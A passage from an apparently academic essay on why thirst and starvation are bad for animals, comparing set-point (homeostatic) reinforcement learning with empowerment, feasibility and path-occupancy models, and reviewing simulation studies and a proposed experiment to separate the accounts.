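A bodily state may be bad for an animal because it leaves the animal with less control over its future. Two cases seem easier to explain this way than with models that count only offspring or survival. A mule that dies of thirst loses no offspring, but it loses the chance to do anything more. A vole in a safe cage may outlive its wild relatives, but it can do much less than they can.

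Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of control over the future in 2005 and called it empowerment. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, describe it as the number of future options an agent has and can perceive. The measure comes from information theory, where a channel's capacity is the most information a sender can get through it. For empowerment, the agent's actions are the message sent, and the state it ends up in is the message received.

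### Counting options in bits

The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; X)

A is the agent's action, X is the state that follows, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. I(A; X) is the mutual information between them:

I(A; X) = H(X) − H(X | A)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the next state, in bits, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which action the agent took.

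If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. An agent that can step north, south, east or west has four possible results, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corridor where it can only go forwards or back, it has two possible results and 1 bit. If it is dead, every action has the same result, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

Empowerment is defined with a maximum over p(a) because it depends on what the agent could do. An agent in the open that always steps north still has 2 bits of empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes empowerment as a property of the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, not of the agent's policy.

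Unreliable actions lower empowerment. If the agent in the corridor slips and stays in place on one move in five, its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.8 bits, even though it can still reach the same places. A dehydrated animal with unsteady legs would lose control in the same way before any place became unreachable.

Over a longer horizon, A is a sequence of n actions and X is the state at the end. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) uses a version in which the imagined agent picks the whole sequence in advance and only its last sensor reading counts.

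In this version of the lake world, the agent never slips, and at each step it can move towards the lake, move away or stand still. Every step uses one unit of water, and the agent drinks as soon as it reaches the lake. Each position counts as one result, and death counts as one result wherever it happens. The table shows the agent's empowerment over six steps.

| Water left | 3 steps from the lake | 6 steps from the lake |
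|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 7 | 3.32 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 6 | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |
| 3 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

(With four units and three steps to go, for instance, the agent must walk straight to the lake to live. It then has three steps left, so it can finish in any of four positions. Death is a fifth result, and log₂ 5 is 2.32.)

Empowerment doesn't track distance from the set-point here. Losing the first three units doesn't reduce it, but losing one more reduces it by a bit near the lake and to zero further away. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that an agent that maximises empowerment will avoid dying even without a penalty for death, because a dead agent has no influence on the world.

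A set-point can also emerge from this calculation without being built into the model. Suppose an agent six steps from the lake is too heavy to move while it carries more than eight units. With ten units it has to stand still for two steps and has 3.17 bits of control over its future, and with nine it stands still for one step and has 3.46. With seven or eight it has 3.70, and with six it has none. Its best level is therefore seven or eight units, and being one unit too low is far worse than being two units too high.

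In the table, death oddly counts as one of the five results open to the agent with four units, so the ability to die adds to its empowerment. If something stopped the agent from dying without opening up a new result, its empowerment would fall from 2.32 bits to 2. A modeller can leave death out of the count, but has to decide beforehand that death isn't an option worth having.

### Ringstrom's case against reward

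Suppose a programmer makes a sign error, and an agent in the lake world receives −1 for each drink instead of +1. The agent learns to stay away from the lake and soon dies. It did well by its only standard, which is reward. Even if it predicted its own death accurately, it could not have learned from that prediction that the reward was wrong.

This weakness is why Ringstrom and Schrater complain that reward functions don't explain why rewarded things matter. They accept that replacing rewards with goals and constraints seems to raise a similar question about where the goals come from. They answer that an agent can use the same predictions both to plan how to reach a goal and to judge whether the goal is worth reaching.

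Ringstrom introduced a "self-preserving agent" of this kind in 2022. Its model of the world includes its own body, and treats water or energy, like position, as a set of states with its own rules of change. Some bodily states are absorbing, meaning that the agent can't leave them once it enters. The agent evaluates a plan by how much it would change the agent's empowerment, which Ringstrom calls valence. Because death removes all control, the agent should steer away from it in advance.

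In the 2025 version, links connect the outside world to the body. Drinking at the lake makes the honey badger fully hydrated, and every other action makes it thirstier by default. Dying of dehydration violates a constraint, but the model has no penalty for being somewhat short of water. A shortage matters because it prevents the badger from reaching some places and carrying out some plans.

### The chance of reaching a goal alive

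The agent first works out how likely it is to reach a goal without breaking a constraint. Ringstrom and Schrater call this number feasibility, κ, and calculate it with the equation

κ(x) = max over a of [f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′)]

Here x is the current state, a is an action, and P(x′ | x, a) is the probability that the action leads to state x′. The other two terms combine f_g, the probability that the agent satisfies the goal now, with f_c, the probability that it breaks no constraint now:

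f₁ = f_g × f_c

f₂ = (1 − f_g) × f_c

So f₁ is the chance that the agent has succeeded, and f₂ is the chance that it hasn't succeeded yet but can carry on. The sum gives its chance of succeeding later.

Suppose the agent in the lake world slips on one move in five and its goal is to reach the lake. At the lake with water left, f₁ is 1, so κ is 1. With no water left, f_c is 0, so both terms are 0 and κ is 0. One step from the lake with two units of water, the agent arrives with probability 0.8. A slip would leave it with one unit, which the next move would use up, so κ is 0.8. With three units, it can slip once and still reach the lake with water left on the next move, so κ is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.

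If several actions give the same feasibility, the agent picks the one that reaches the goal soonest on average.

Without discounting, κ is the same as the value function of the lake agent that earned 1 for its first drink, so the equation is not a large break with reward. The larger difference is that Ringstrom and Schrater's agent also stores the probability of each way the attempt could end, including where and when. For the agent with three units, these probabilities are 0.8 for success after one move, 0.16 for success after two and 0.04 for failure. The probabilities always add up to 1.

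A discounted value combines the time and probability of arrival into one number. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1, a value of 0.81 could mean that the agent is certain to arrive in two steps, or that it has an 81% chance of already being there and will otherwise fail. The two cases leave it with different amounts of water and very different risks. Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that a programmer could recover the lost information from a reward-trained agent by running its policy forward and tracking where it ends up. But this requires a second calculation that doesn't use the value function.

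### Joining short plans into long ones

A record of where and when one plan ends can serve as the starting point for the next. To find the chance that two plans in a row end at state x₂ after t steps, the agent adds up every way of splitting the time between them:

η₁₂(x₂, t | x) = Σ η₂(x₂, t − t₁ | x₁) × η₁(x₁, t₁ | x)

η₁ and η₂ are the records for the two plans, and the sum covers every state x₁ and time t₁ at which the first plan might end.

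Suppose that each of two legs of a journey takes one step with probability 0.8 or two steps with probability 0.16, and that the agent otherwise walks into a fire. The whole journey takes two steps with probability 0.64, three with 0.256 and four with 0.0256. If the agent sets out with four units of water and uses one per step, the four-step journey kills it, so its chance of arriving alive is 0.64 + 0.256 = 0.896. The agent worked out the movement without considering water, then added the water using only the travel time.

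The number of combinations of location and bodily state grows quickly with the number of needs an agent has. A grid of 100 squares with 10 levels each of water, energy and temperature has 100,000 combinations, and each further 10-level variable multiplies the total by ten. Ringstrom and Schrater prove that, within a region where the body changes in a consistent way, the agent can solve the movement problem on the grid and forecast each bodily variable separately. They contrast this with homeostatic reinforcement learning, where the value function has to cover all the combinations at once.

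In one example, an agent has to cross a hot region to reach a goal, and would overheat if it went straight there. It goes part of the way, detours into a cold region, and re-enters the heat closer to the goal before it can freeze. It lets itself get so cold because that allows it to cross the remaining heat without overheating. An agent that only tried to stay at a target temperature would have no reason to do this.

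The honey badger has a harder task. It has to deliver honey and flowers to its friend, who lives beyond the mountains. The door through the mountains needs a key, which a sleeping bear guards. The badger has to get the key before it picks up the honey or flowers, because their smell would wake the bear. On the way it must avoid a fire and drink at the lake. Each move goes in the intended direction 95% of the time.

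Ringstrom and Schrater's search rejects sequences in which the badger collects things in the wrong order, and one in which it is certain to die of thirst. The best sequence succeeds with probability 0.3 and violates a constraint with probability 0.7. The odds are poor partly because the method fixes the order of plans before the badger sets out, so it can't decide to go back for another drink after a slow stretch. Ringstrom and Schrater leave adaptive plans for future work.

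The badger example also shows that feasibility alone doesn't make death bad. An agent that maximises κ treats death the same as any other failure to reach the goal. It would therefore choose a plan with a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of death over one with a 29% chance of success and a 71% chance of going home unharmed.

### Valence and the value of a key

Valence fills this gap. For a plan that takes the agent from state s to state s′, it is

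valence = E(s′) − E(s)

and the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected valence. Suppose that the badger starts with 2 bits and that every violation kills it. The journey then has a positive valence only if success would leave the badger with more than 2/0.3, or about 6.7 bits. Otherwise it should stay at home, however much its friend likes honey.

Ringstrom and Schrater also use the formula to value single objects. They compare two copies of a grid world with a locked door, one where the agent has the key and one where it doesn't. The key's value at each square is the agent's empowerment with the key minus its empowerment without it.

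They did this in two ways. When they counted sequences of three ordinary moves, the key was valuable only close to the door, because the agent can't get through the door in three moves from anywhere else. When they instead counted sequences of three goals, and let the agent take as many moves as it needed to reach each one, the key was valuable everywhere on the map. The second result seems closer to how people value keys, since people keep their keys when they are away from home.

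The comparison illustrates the theory well but doesn't test its account of thirst, because Ringstrom and Schrater held the agent's internal state constant. The maps show the value of a key but not of a drink. The formula would apply to a drink in the same way. For example, an agent that could complete eight errands with a full reserve of water but only two with its present reserve would gain 2 bits by drinking.

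Without the key, the agent could perform only one task, so its goal-level empowerment was 0 at every square. A dead agent also scores 0, so by this measure the keyless agent would lose nothing by dying, although it can still walk around. Listing more goals would solve the problem in this world, and a real animal always has more than one thing it can do, but the badness of death would then depend on how the modeller divided the agent's life into goals.

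### The dispute over expected utility

An expected-utility maximiser assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Some people in AI safety think that agents approach this ideal as they become more capable. After Ringstrom's 2022 paper appeared, one reader argued in an online discussion that the paper's agent proved them wrong, because it preserves itself and pursues goals without maximising any total over its lifetime. The reader said that adding up empowerment over time doesn't give a meaningful amount of information that could count as utility, but accepted that such agents might still seek power as a means to their ends.

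Ringstrom discusses video games that limit how much money a character can carry, say to 999 coins. If a designer rewards an agent for each coin, the agent will value coins it can't keep. Ringstrom's agent instead represents money as a state with a maximum, which also lets it plan to spend the money later.

Another participant replied that reward and utility are different concepts, and that an agent can maximise expected utility without reward. This seems right about the published agent. A utility function can also have a ceiling of 999. All of the agent's plans start from the same state, so choosing the plan with the highest expected valence means choosing the one with the highest expected empowerment at the end. For a fixed world-model and horizon, this is expected-utility maximisation, with the empowerment of the final state as the utility. If the agent must choose between a certain 3 bits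 of empowerment and an even chance of 5 bits or death, it takes the 3 bits, because the gamble averages 2.5.

A modeller can also add up empowerment over time. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* treats it as a reward at each step and calculates the long-run average. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) builds it into a value function alongside ordinary reward. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) quotes the 2019 paper's equation, which has one weight on reward and another on empowerment, and considers the case where the weight on reward is zero. The total can serve as a utility even if it is not the capacity of any channel.

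The first reader's claim reflects a real mathematical difference. In an ordinary value function, the value of each state depends on the values of neighbouring states. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) observes that empowerment has no such recursive form, so the modeller has to solve a separate problem for every state. Empowerment is therefore an unusual utility to compute, but once it has been computed, the agent can average it like any other.

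A better argument for the first reader is that the agent's world-model changes as it learns. When it learns to swim, it can reach the far side of the lake, so its empowerment on the near shore rises even though the shore hasn't changed. No fixed table of outcomes and utilities describes such an agent throughout its life. Defenders of expected utility can restore a fixed table by including what the agent knows in the description of each outcome, but this makes the theory less informative, because nobody can fill in the table without knowing what the agent will learn.

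Ringstrom now works on agents that aren't limited to expected value, because a user could change their decision theory when running them. Such an agent could be a counterexample, unlike the 2022 agent.

### Choosing how far to look ahead

Empowerment can change greatly with the number of steps. The next table covers agents six steps from the lake, under the same rules and with no weight problem.

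| Steps ahead | 10 units of water | 7 units of water | 4 units of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |
| 6 | 3.70 bits | 3.70 bits | 0 bits |
| 7 | 3.81 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| 15 | 3.46 bits | 3.46 bits | 0 bits |

The agent with four units of water is certain to die, but over three steps it appears as well off as the others. Having seven units instead of ten lowers the measure by more than 2 bits over seven steps, but makes no difference over fifteen, because both agents can reach the lake, fill up and then go to the same places. From fifteen steps on, the measure only separates agents that can survive from agents that can't, as the viability kernel does, so a moderate shortage of water no longer counts as bad.

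Ringstrom and Schrater's move from steps to goals makes it practical to look much further ahead, but someone still has to choose the number of goals. McNamara and colleagues showed that, in their survival models, the relative values of different reserves stabilize as the period grows. In the lake world the values also stabilize, but survivable shortages end up making no difference to them. If the agent could slip, a shortage would still matter in the long run, but mostly because it would raise the chance of dying on the way to the lake.

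An advocate of empowerment might sensibly answer that different horizons suit different harms, such as a minute for a cramp and two months for a broken leg. But each state then has several values, one for each horizon, and an animal choosing between a cramp and a small risk of a broken leg needs a way to combine them.

### The cost of the calculation

An agent with four possible moves has about a million sequences of ten moves and more than a trillion sequences of twenty. Each state also needs its own maximisation. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* does this with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard iterative method for finding a channel's capacity.

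Planning by goals reduces the computation needed. In another of Ringstrom and Schrater's examples, an agent earns a dollar each time it collects passengers from two hotels and takes them to the airport, and it needs ten dollars to get into a club. Ten trips take 30 steps, each with three possible sub-goals, so a full search covers 3³⁰ sequences, or about 206 trillion. If the agent can also treat a whole trip as one action, it has to consider only 4¹⁰, about a million. Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that the search can still grow exponentially in larger problems. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, instead provide a more efficient algorithm for calculating empowerment itself.

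*C-STEP* (2026) points out that if an agent's position is continuous and its actions have exact results, its empowerment is infinite in every state, because it could encode any message in the decimal places of its position. The paper therefore redefines empowerment for such agents as the logarithm of the volume of states they can reach. This works for comparing living agents, but a dead agent stuck at a single point can reach a volume of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Death therefore scores 0 bits under the original definition and is infinitely bad under the new one, and the difference comes from how the modeller describes space.

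Calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation, which is a practical problem for programmers and a strong objection to the idea that animals calculate their own. This does little to weaken the consequence account, because a shortage of water could be bad for an animal by taking away its options even if no one could count them.

### Pain that leaves every option open

If two people are equally able to walk, think and work, but one of them has a toothache, their empowerment is the same. On these models the toothache therefore has no valence, even though it is clearly bad. Real toothaches do interfere with thinking and sleep, and a theory based on control can explain why that is bad, but not why the person would still want the pain to stop if it interfered with nothing.

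Mutual information depends on how many results an agent can bring about and how reliably, not on whether they are pleasant. If a modeller added pain to the agent's state, being able to end the pain would count as an extra option, but being able to start it would count for just as much. Similarly, a caged vole with buttons for eight colours of light has 3 bits of mutual information, more than the 2 bits of a free vole choosing between four directions.

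Empowerment also doesn't explain why thirst is bad for a patient who will die tomorrow. Over any period longer than a day, the patient's empowerment is zero with or without a glass of water. Over shorter periods, the water raises empowerment only if it helps the patient do something.

The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* derives many human drives from empowerment but accepts that empowerment can't be the only value. This is probably the most defensible position, because it keeps lost control as one reason why bodily states are bad, and perhaps the main reason for starvation and dehydration, while allowing suffering to be another.

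### Why control should matter

Ringstrom and Schrater write that neither feasibility nor valence involves "received quantities", because the agent derives both from its world-model. This is true of the amounts, since how bad it is to lose three units of water follows once a programmer has specified the lake, the body and the horizon. But the programmer also told the agent to prefer more empowerment to less. The sign error that ruined the reward-trained agent would make this one minimise empowerment and try to die as soon as possible, even with the same world-model.

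*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) uses the name "homungoalus" for the regress in which every goal needs a further goal to explain it. To stop the regress, the paper proposes a hierarchy with a single unchanging objective at the top, such as survival, exploration or empowerment. Thirst is a temporary drive that serves this objective. The hierarchy explains why an agent should get thirsty, but the regress stops at the top because the paper defines the top objective as needing no further goal.

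One defence of these models is that control is useful for nearly anything an agent might want. A badger that can cross the mountains can visit its friend, look for food or escape from the bear, so it has a reason to stay hydrated before it knows which it will need to do. Ringstrom suggests in *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization* that empowerment could be especially good at generating goals for agents that keep learning throughout their lives. The premise that control is widely useful is much weaker than a list of set-points. But it makes control valuable as a means, so the defence still needs something worth wanting for its own sake.

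A different defence comes from enactive AI, which tries to build agents whose values are their own. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge propose empowerment as a "truly intrinsic value function" because it depends on the agent's embodiment. A fish and a cat beside the same pond have different options, so the pond has a different value for each, and no designer has to specify either value. This is a good argument that the content of the values comes from the body, but a weaker one that losing control is bad for whatever has the body. A thermostat that can turn a heater on or off has 1 bit of empowerment over the temperature of a room. If the heater breaks, the thermostat loses that empowerment, but nothing bad has happened to the thermostat itself.

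Ringstrom and Schrater can exclude thermostats because they define an agent as a system that can interpret what something means for its own workings and act on that as a reason. Excluding thermostats is plausible, but the definition may also exclude many simple animals, since they may have no model of their own future either. A worm drying out on a pavement is losing control over what happens to it, whether or not it can represent the loss. Anyone who thinks this is bad for the worm needs a reason that doesn't depend on the worm's ability to understand the loss.

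## What simulated agents do under each kind of objective

A programmer can give a simulated agent the objective of staying near a set-point or of keeping many future options available. Simulations like these can show whether an agent without a set-point will still feed itself, and how well an agent with one survives. They can't show what makes starvation bad for an animal, because the programmer has already decided what counts as bad for the agent.

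### Learning to stay near a set-point

In the original version of homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent's internal state stays the same while it does nothing, so an agent at its set-point could stop acting. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent with a body whose internal resources deplete even when it does nothing. The agent can walk, run, turn, eat and sleep in a closed area with four resources. It is given its distance from each set-point from the start, but it has to learn how its body and the world respond to its actions. After training, it predicted the smallest future deviations from its set-points near whichever resource it lacked.

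*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version with two resources, which have set-points of 1 and 2. The agent started with very little of either. Both stores fell below zero while it explored, and the simulation continued. After about 3,000 iterations neither store fell below 1, and by 14,000 the agent walked straight to the resources when it needed them.

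An animal would be dead if its water level fell below zero. According to the 2024 paper, a very low level could kill an agent, but the simulation leaves death out, so the agent learned from shortages that no animal could survive. The result shows that an agent can learn to feed itself from its distance to a set-point, but not that it learns better this way than from another signal, because there was no other agent to compare it with.

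An agent with a fixed set-point can also learn to shiver before the cold arrives, as it should under the drive formula. In a simulation that Yoshida and colleagues describe, a bell rings before the agent's surroundings turn cold, and with practice the agent starts to shiver at the bell.

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two agents that both pursue set-points. Each lived for 30,000 steps on a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. Each agent had four internal levels, which started at 0.5, had set-points of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The monolithic agent received one reward for reducing its combined drive. The modular agent had a separate learner for each resource and took the action with the highest total score across the four learners. Both agents had about 1.09 million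 adjustable parameters.

The modular agent reached stable levels sooner than the monolithic agent. It also did well with almost no random exploration, while the monolithic agent did better the longer it explored at the start. Halfway through the run, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the four levels at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. The monolithic agent lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, but the modular agent kept them steady.

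The unfamiliar reading may have confused the monolithic agent's network, but the drive formula may also have contributed. With the exponents that Dulberg and colleagues used, a food module whose level rises from two units short to one unit short gets a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. If another level is stuck 15 units above its set-point and the rest are on target, the monolithic agent gets

√(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴) ≈ 0.03

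for the same meal. Under the combined drive, an agent that is stuck far from one target has little reason to look after the others. Whether that is sensible depends on what the stuck level does to the agent, and in this simulation it did nothing.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extended the comparison to other environments. Modular agents coped better when the environment changed and still maintained themselves well as the number of needs grew.

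### A target that rises under stress

Khan and Lowe (2024) let the set-point move in *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*. Their agent has two needs, energy and "socialness", which range from 0 to 1 and fall by 0.03 per step. Eating adds 0.4 to energy if food is present, and playing adds 0.4 to socialness if a friend is present. Food and a friend each appear on one step in five, and exploring guarantees that both appear on the next step. The agent dies if its energy reaches 0, but not if its socialness does.

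Both set-points start at 0.7. The agent gets a hunger signal whenever its energy is below the set-point, no matter how far below. In two of the four versions, a simulated stress hormone, cortisol, moves the energy set-point. Cortisol rises when the agent's observations become more surprising or when it can't decide what to do. Khan and Lowe say the set-point rises with cortisol, but their printed equation would lower it, so the equation probably contains a mistake. Khan and Lowe ran each version ten times, for 300 steps each time.

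| Version | Share of the run survived | Closeness to set-points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set-point, no learning | 41% | 49% |
| Fixed set-point, learning | 68% | 75% |
| Moving set-point, no learning | 89% | 96% |
| Moving set-point, learning | 96% | 81% |

In the third version, the energy set-point rose to about 0.81, so the agent became hungry with 27 steps of energy left instead of 23. But no version had a set-point fixed at 0.81, so it isn't clear whether the agent lived longer because its set-point responded to stress or because its set-point was higher.

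The last two rows rank differently by survival than by closeness. The agent in the fourth version survived longest, but it let its socialness fall far below target. This counts against it on the distance account but doesn't matter on a survival-based consequence account, because low socialness could not kill the agent. The difference in survival between the two versions is small for ten runs each, so more runs could change the survival ranking.

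### A bridge across lava

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* tests an agent with no set-point in a world of blocks inspired by *Minecraft*. The agent can walk, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. It has 12 possible actions, so there are about 15 quadrillion possible sequences of 15 actions. To estimate its empowerment in a state, the agent tries 1,000 of these sequences at random in its model of the world and counts the different places where they end. It then takes whichever action leads to the state with the highest count.

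In one experiment, the agent starts on the smaller side of a world divided by a stream of lava. It dies if it stands next to lava, and a dead agent can't move. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* reports that the agent usually took a block of earth from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed, all within 50 turns. The agent had no penalty for dying and no instruction to build a bridge. Holding a block gave it more places to go, and so did putting the block over the lava.

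In another experiment the lava slowly spread across the ground. The agent mostly ignored the lava until about turn 10, when it began to cut off places the agent could otherwise have reached. From the same starting position, some agents then made an island, some dug tunnels and others stopped the lava with a dam and a trench.

These agents avoid death only because the programmers made dead agents unable to move. If death had instead let them move through walls, the same objective would have led them into the lava. The agents also never get hungry or thirsty, so the experiments don't show how they would treat their own internal state.

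### Starvation as the end of variety

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues gave their agents a body that can starve. They propose the maximum occupancy principle, which holds that an agent's goal is to make its future sequence of actions and states as varied as possible. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this as a reversal of the usual view of curiosity, because the agent seeks rewarding states so that it can go on living and exploring, rather than exploring to get rewards.

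The value of a state s is the expected total

V(s) = Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

H(A | sₜ) measures how unpredictable the agent's action is at step t, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) measures how unpredictable the result of that action is. The weights α and β determine how much each term counts, and γ is the discount factor. In the main food experiment, α was 1 and β was 0, so only the unpredictability of the agent's actions counted.

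An agent that picks among nine moves with equal probability scores ln 9, about 2.2, at that step. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so it scores ln 1 = 0 at every later step. Starvation is bad for this agent because it ends the variety in its moves. No step can score below zero, so dying is never better than staying alive, though it can be for an agent that adds up changes in drive.

Unlike empowerment, this objective counts what an agent does, so a path-occupancy agent has to keep using its options.

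When β is 0, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(γV), where V is the value of the next state and γ sets how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose an agent is about to run out of energy, and one of its nine moves reaches food while the other eight lead to death. Each fatal move has a weight of e⁰ = 1. If γ is 0.99, life after the meal is worth up to 2.2/0.01 = 220, and the agent will practically always eat. If γ is 0.5, life after the meal is worth at most 2.2/0.5 = 4.4, which gives eating a weight of about 9, so the agent eats only about 9 times in 17.

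The main food experiment took place in four connected rooms, each with food in a corner. Agents could hold 100 units of energy, lost one per step and gained ten from a visit to food. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the path-occupancy agent with one whose reward was food and one that moved at random. The path-occupancy agent built up its energy and travelled through all four rooms, but when its energy was low it headed for food with little or no variation. The food-rewarded agent spent most of its time near one source, and the random agent died before exploring much of the area.

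In another experiment, a mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it. The path-occupancy mouse fled from the cat when it had plenty of energy and risked capture when it was close to starving. It often lured the cat around an obstacle to reach the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse that earned a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

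Neither mouse had a target for its energy, yet the path-occupancy mouse took greater risks when hungry, as the vole does in McNamara and colleagues' survival model. We can't tell from these experiments which objective keeps an agent alive longer, because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues added random moves to the rewarded agents and adjusted the amount so that both kinds of agent would live equally long.

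### Three objectives on one grid

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, from September 2026, compares path occupancy, empowerment and active inference in the same grid of 25 squares, with food sources in opposite corners. Food comes and goes, and an agent can tell whether a source has any only by standing on it. Agents hold up to 30 units of energy and gain 15 from a meal.

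The active-inference agent tended to settle at one food source. How firmly it did so depended on d, a parameter that controls how strictly it picks the action that looks best. With d at 0.5, it visited most of the grid and survived 539 steps on average, compared with 4,883 steps with d at 10, when it spent 99.8% of its time at a single source. The path-occupancy agent visited both sources in 94% of its lives. When d was 0.8, the two agents had similar lifespans, but the path-occupancy agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active-inference agent 3.8 times.

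The active-inference agent in this study has no set-point. It prefers all living states equally and gives a low preference only to having no energy, so having one unit is no worse in itself than having 30. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that in a predictable world a similar agent behaves exactly like one that gets a reward of 1 for each step it is alive. All three agents on the grid therefore avoid low energy because of what it leads to, so the study does not compare the distance account with the consequence account. None of the other studies described here puts a set-point agent and a consequence-based agent in the same world either.

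The 2026 study also varied the penalty for dying. With a penalty of 0, the active-inference agent ranked being nearly dead above being full of energy, unless d was high, because every step of life added to the total it was trying to minimise and death stopped the additions without a penalty. With a penalty of 1,382, the agent became very cautious and lived far longer, but it explored little.

The higher figure follows from the agent's preferences, which treat having no energy as a one-in-a-million state. This gives a penalty of −ln(0.000001), or about 13.8, per step. Applying that penalty forever with a discount factor of 0.99 gives a total of 1,382. The study's main results use a penalty of 100, because at that value the agent both survived and explored. This is a reasonable choice for studying exploration, but it means the designers set the penalty for death partly by looking at the behaviour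 it produced.

### When a proxy does better than the real aim

*Where do rewards come from* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treTreats the choice of reward as a search problem. A designer can give agents many reward functions and keep the one whose agents turn out fittest, and that reward function need not be fitness itself.

If an agent knew its world perfectly and could calculate without limit, no proxy objective would serve it better than fitness. But a proxy can help an agent that has to learn. Suppose it has to survive for 20 days by visiting two springs, one of which is often dry. If its only reward is for being alive on day 20, it learns nothing until the choice of spring no longer matters. With a reward for every drink, it can find the better spring within a few days.

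Dulberg and colleagues found something similar when they tuned the monolithic agent. Of the discount factors they tried, 0.5 kept the agent closest to its set-points on average over the last 15,000 steps. With that factor, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one. The agent did best over the long run when it was trained to ignore nearly all of the future, perhaps because nearby rewards are easier to predict.

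A proxy can also work badly. Laurencon and colleagues mention an experiment by Yoshida and others in which a simple reward for capturing food didn't teach an agent to regulate its internal state. Evolved drives can work badly too, as the human appetite for rich food does where food is plentiful.

The success of set-point agents is weak evidence for the distance account, because they would also do well if the set-point were only a proxy for survival that was easy to learn from.

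### Choices the designers made

In the path-occupancy experiments, hunger does no harm until the agent dies. An agent with one unit of energy moves as well as one with a full store, whereas real starvation weakens an animal long before it dies. These simulations therefore can't test whether weakness is bad in its own right. Laurencon and colleagues' agents do get tired, but from moving and staying awake, not from lack of food.

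How far ahead the agent looks also matters. On the 2026 grid, the empowerment agent looked five steps ahead, but the food sources were eight moves apart. It stayed near one source and could not take the other into account. Looking ten steps ahead would have taken too much computation, so the agent's behaviour may reflect that limit more than what empowerment favours.

Under a consequence-based objective, much of what an agent does depends on what its designers have made fatal. Khan and Lowe could have made loneliness fatal by changing one line of code. Low socialness would then have become dangerous, although its distance from the set-point would not have changed.

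### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A better experiment would keep the set-point fixed and change what happens to an agent that misses it. Suppose an agent can hold 10 units of water and has a set-point of 6. It has to choose between spending the next ten days at 4 units and spending them at 8, both of which are two units from the set-point.

In the first world, an agent at 4 units has a 10% chance of dying each day and an agent at 8 is safe. The experimenters train a distance agent there and choose the drive function that works best, which will count shortages and ignore surpluses. They then keep that function fixed and move the agent to other worlds, along with a second agent whose objective is to survive.

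| World | Ten-day survival at 4 units | Ten-day survival at 8 units | Distance agent's choice | Survival agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage kills | 35% | 100% | 8 | 8 |
| Surplus kills | 100% | 35% | 8 | 4 |
| Neither kills | 100% | 100% | 8 | Either |

The agents should have the same body, learning method and discount factor, and equal practice in every world. They should also be able to see which world they are in, for example from the colour of the ground. Otherwise the survival agent might keep choosing 8 in the second world only because it hadn't noticed the change.

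The experimenters have to fix the drive function in advance. If they fitted a new function to each world, an agent using it would make the same choices as the survival agent, as with the wet and dry climates.

A fourth world, in which a shortage slowed the agent down without killing it, could distinguish between versions of the consequence account. An agent whose only objective was survival would have no preference, while one that maximised empowerment would choose 8.

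The experimenters should also do the reverse, keeping the dangers of the first world and moving the set-point. With a set-point of 3, neither 4 nor 8 units counts as a shortage. The distance agent would no longer have a reason to avoid 4, where its chance of surviving is 35%, while the survival agent would still choose 8.

Two studies each come close to doing half of this. Khan and Lowe moved the target and kept death at zero energy, but they had no survival agent for comparison. The 2026 grid study kept the agent's preferences fixed and changed the penalty for death, but only in the agent's calculations; dying had the same effect in the world each time.

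The simulated agents' choices in the table follow from their objectives, so a reader can work them out without running the experiment. Running it would show how quickly each agent adapts and how many die before adapting. The choices would be more informative in an agent whose objective nobody wrote, such as a rat.

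## Experiments and field studies on animals

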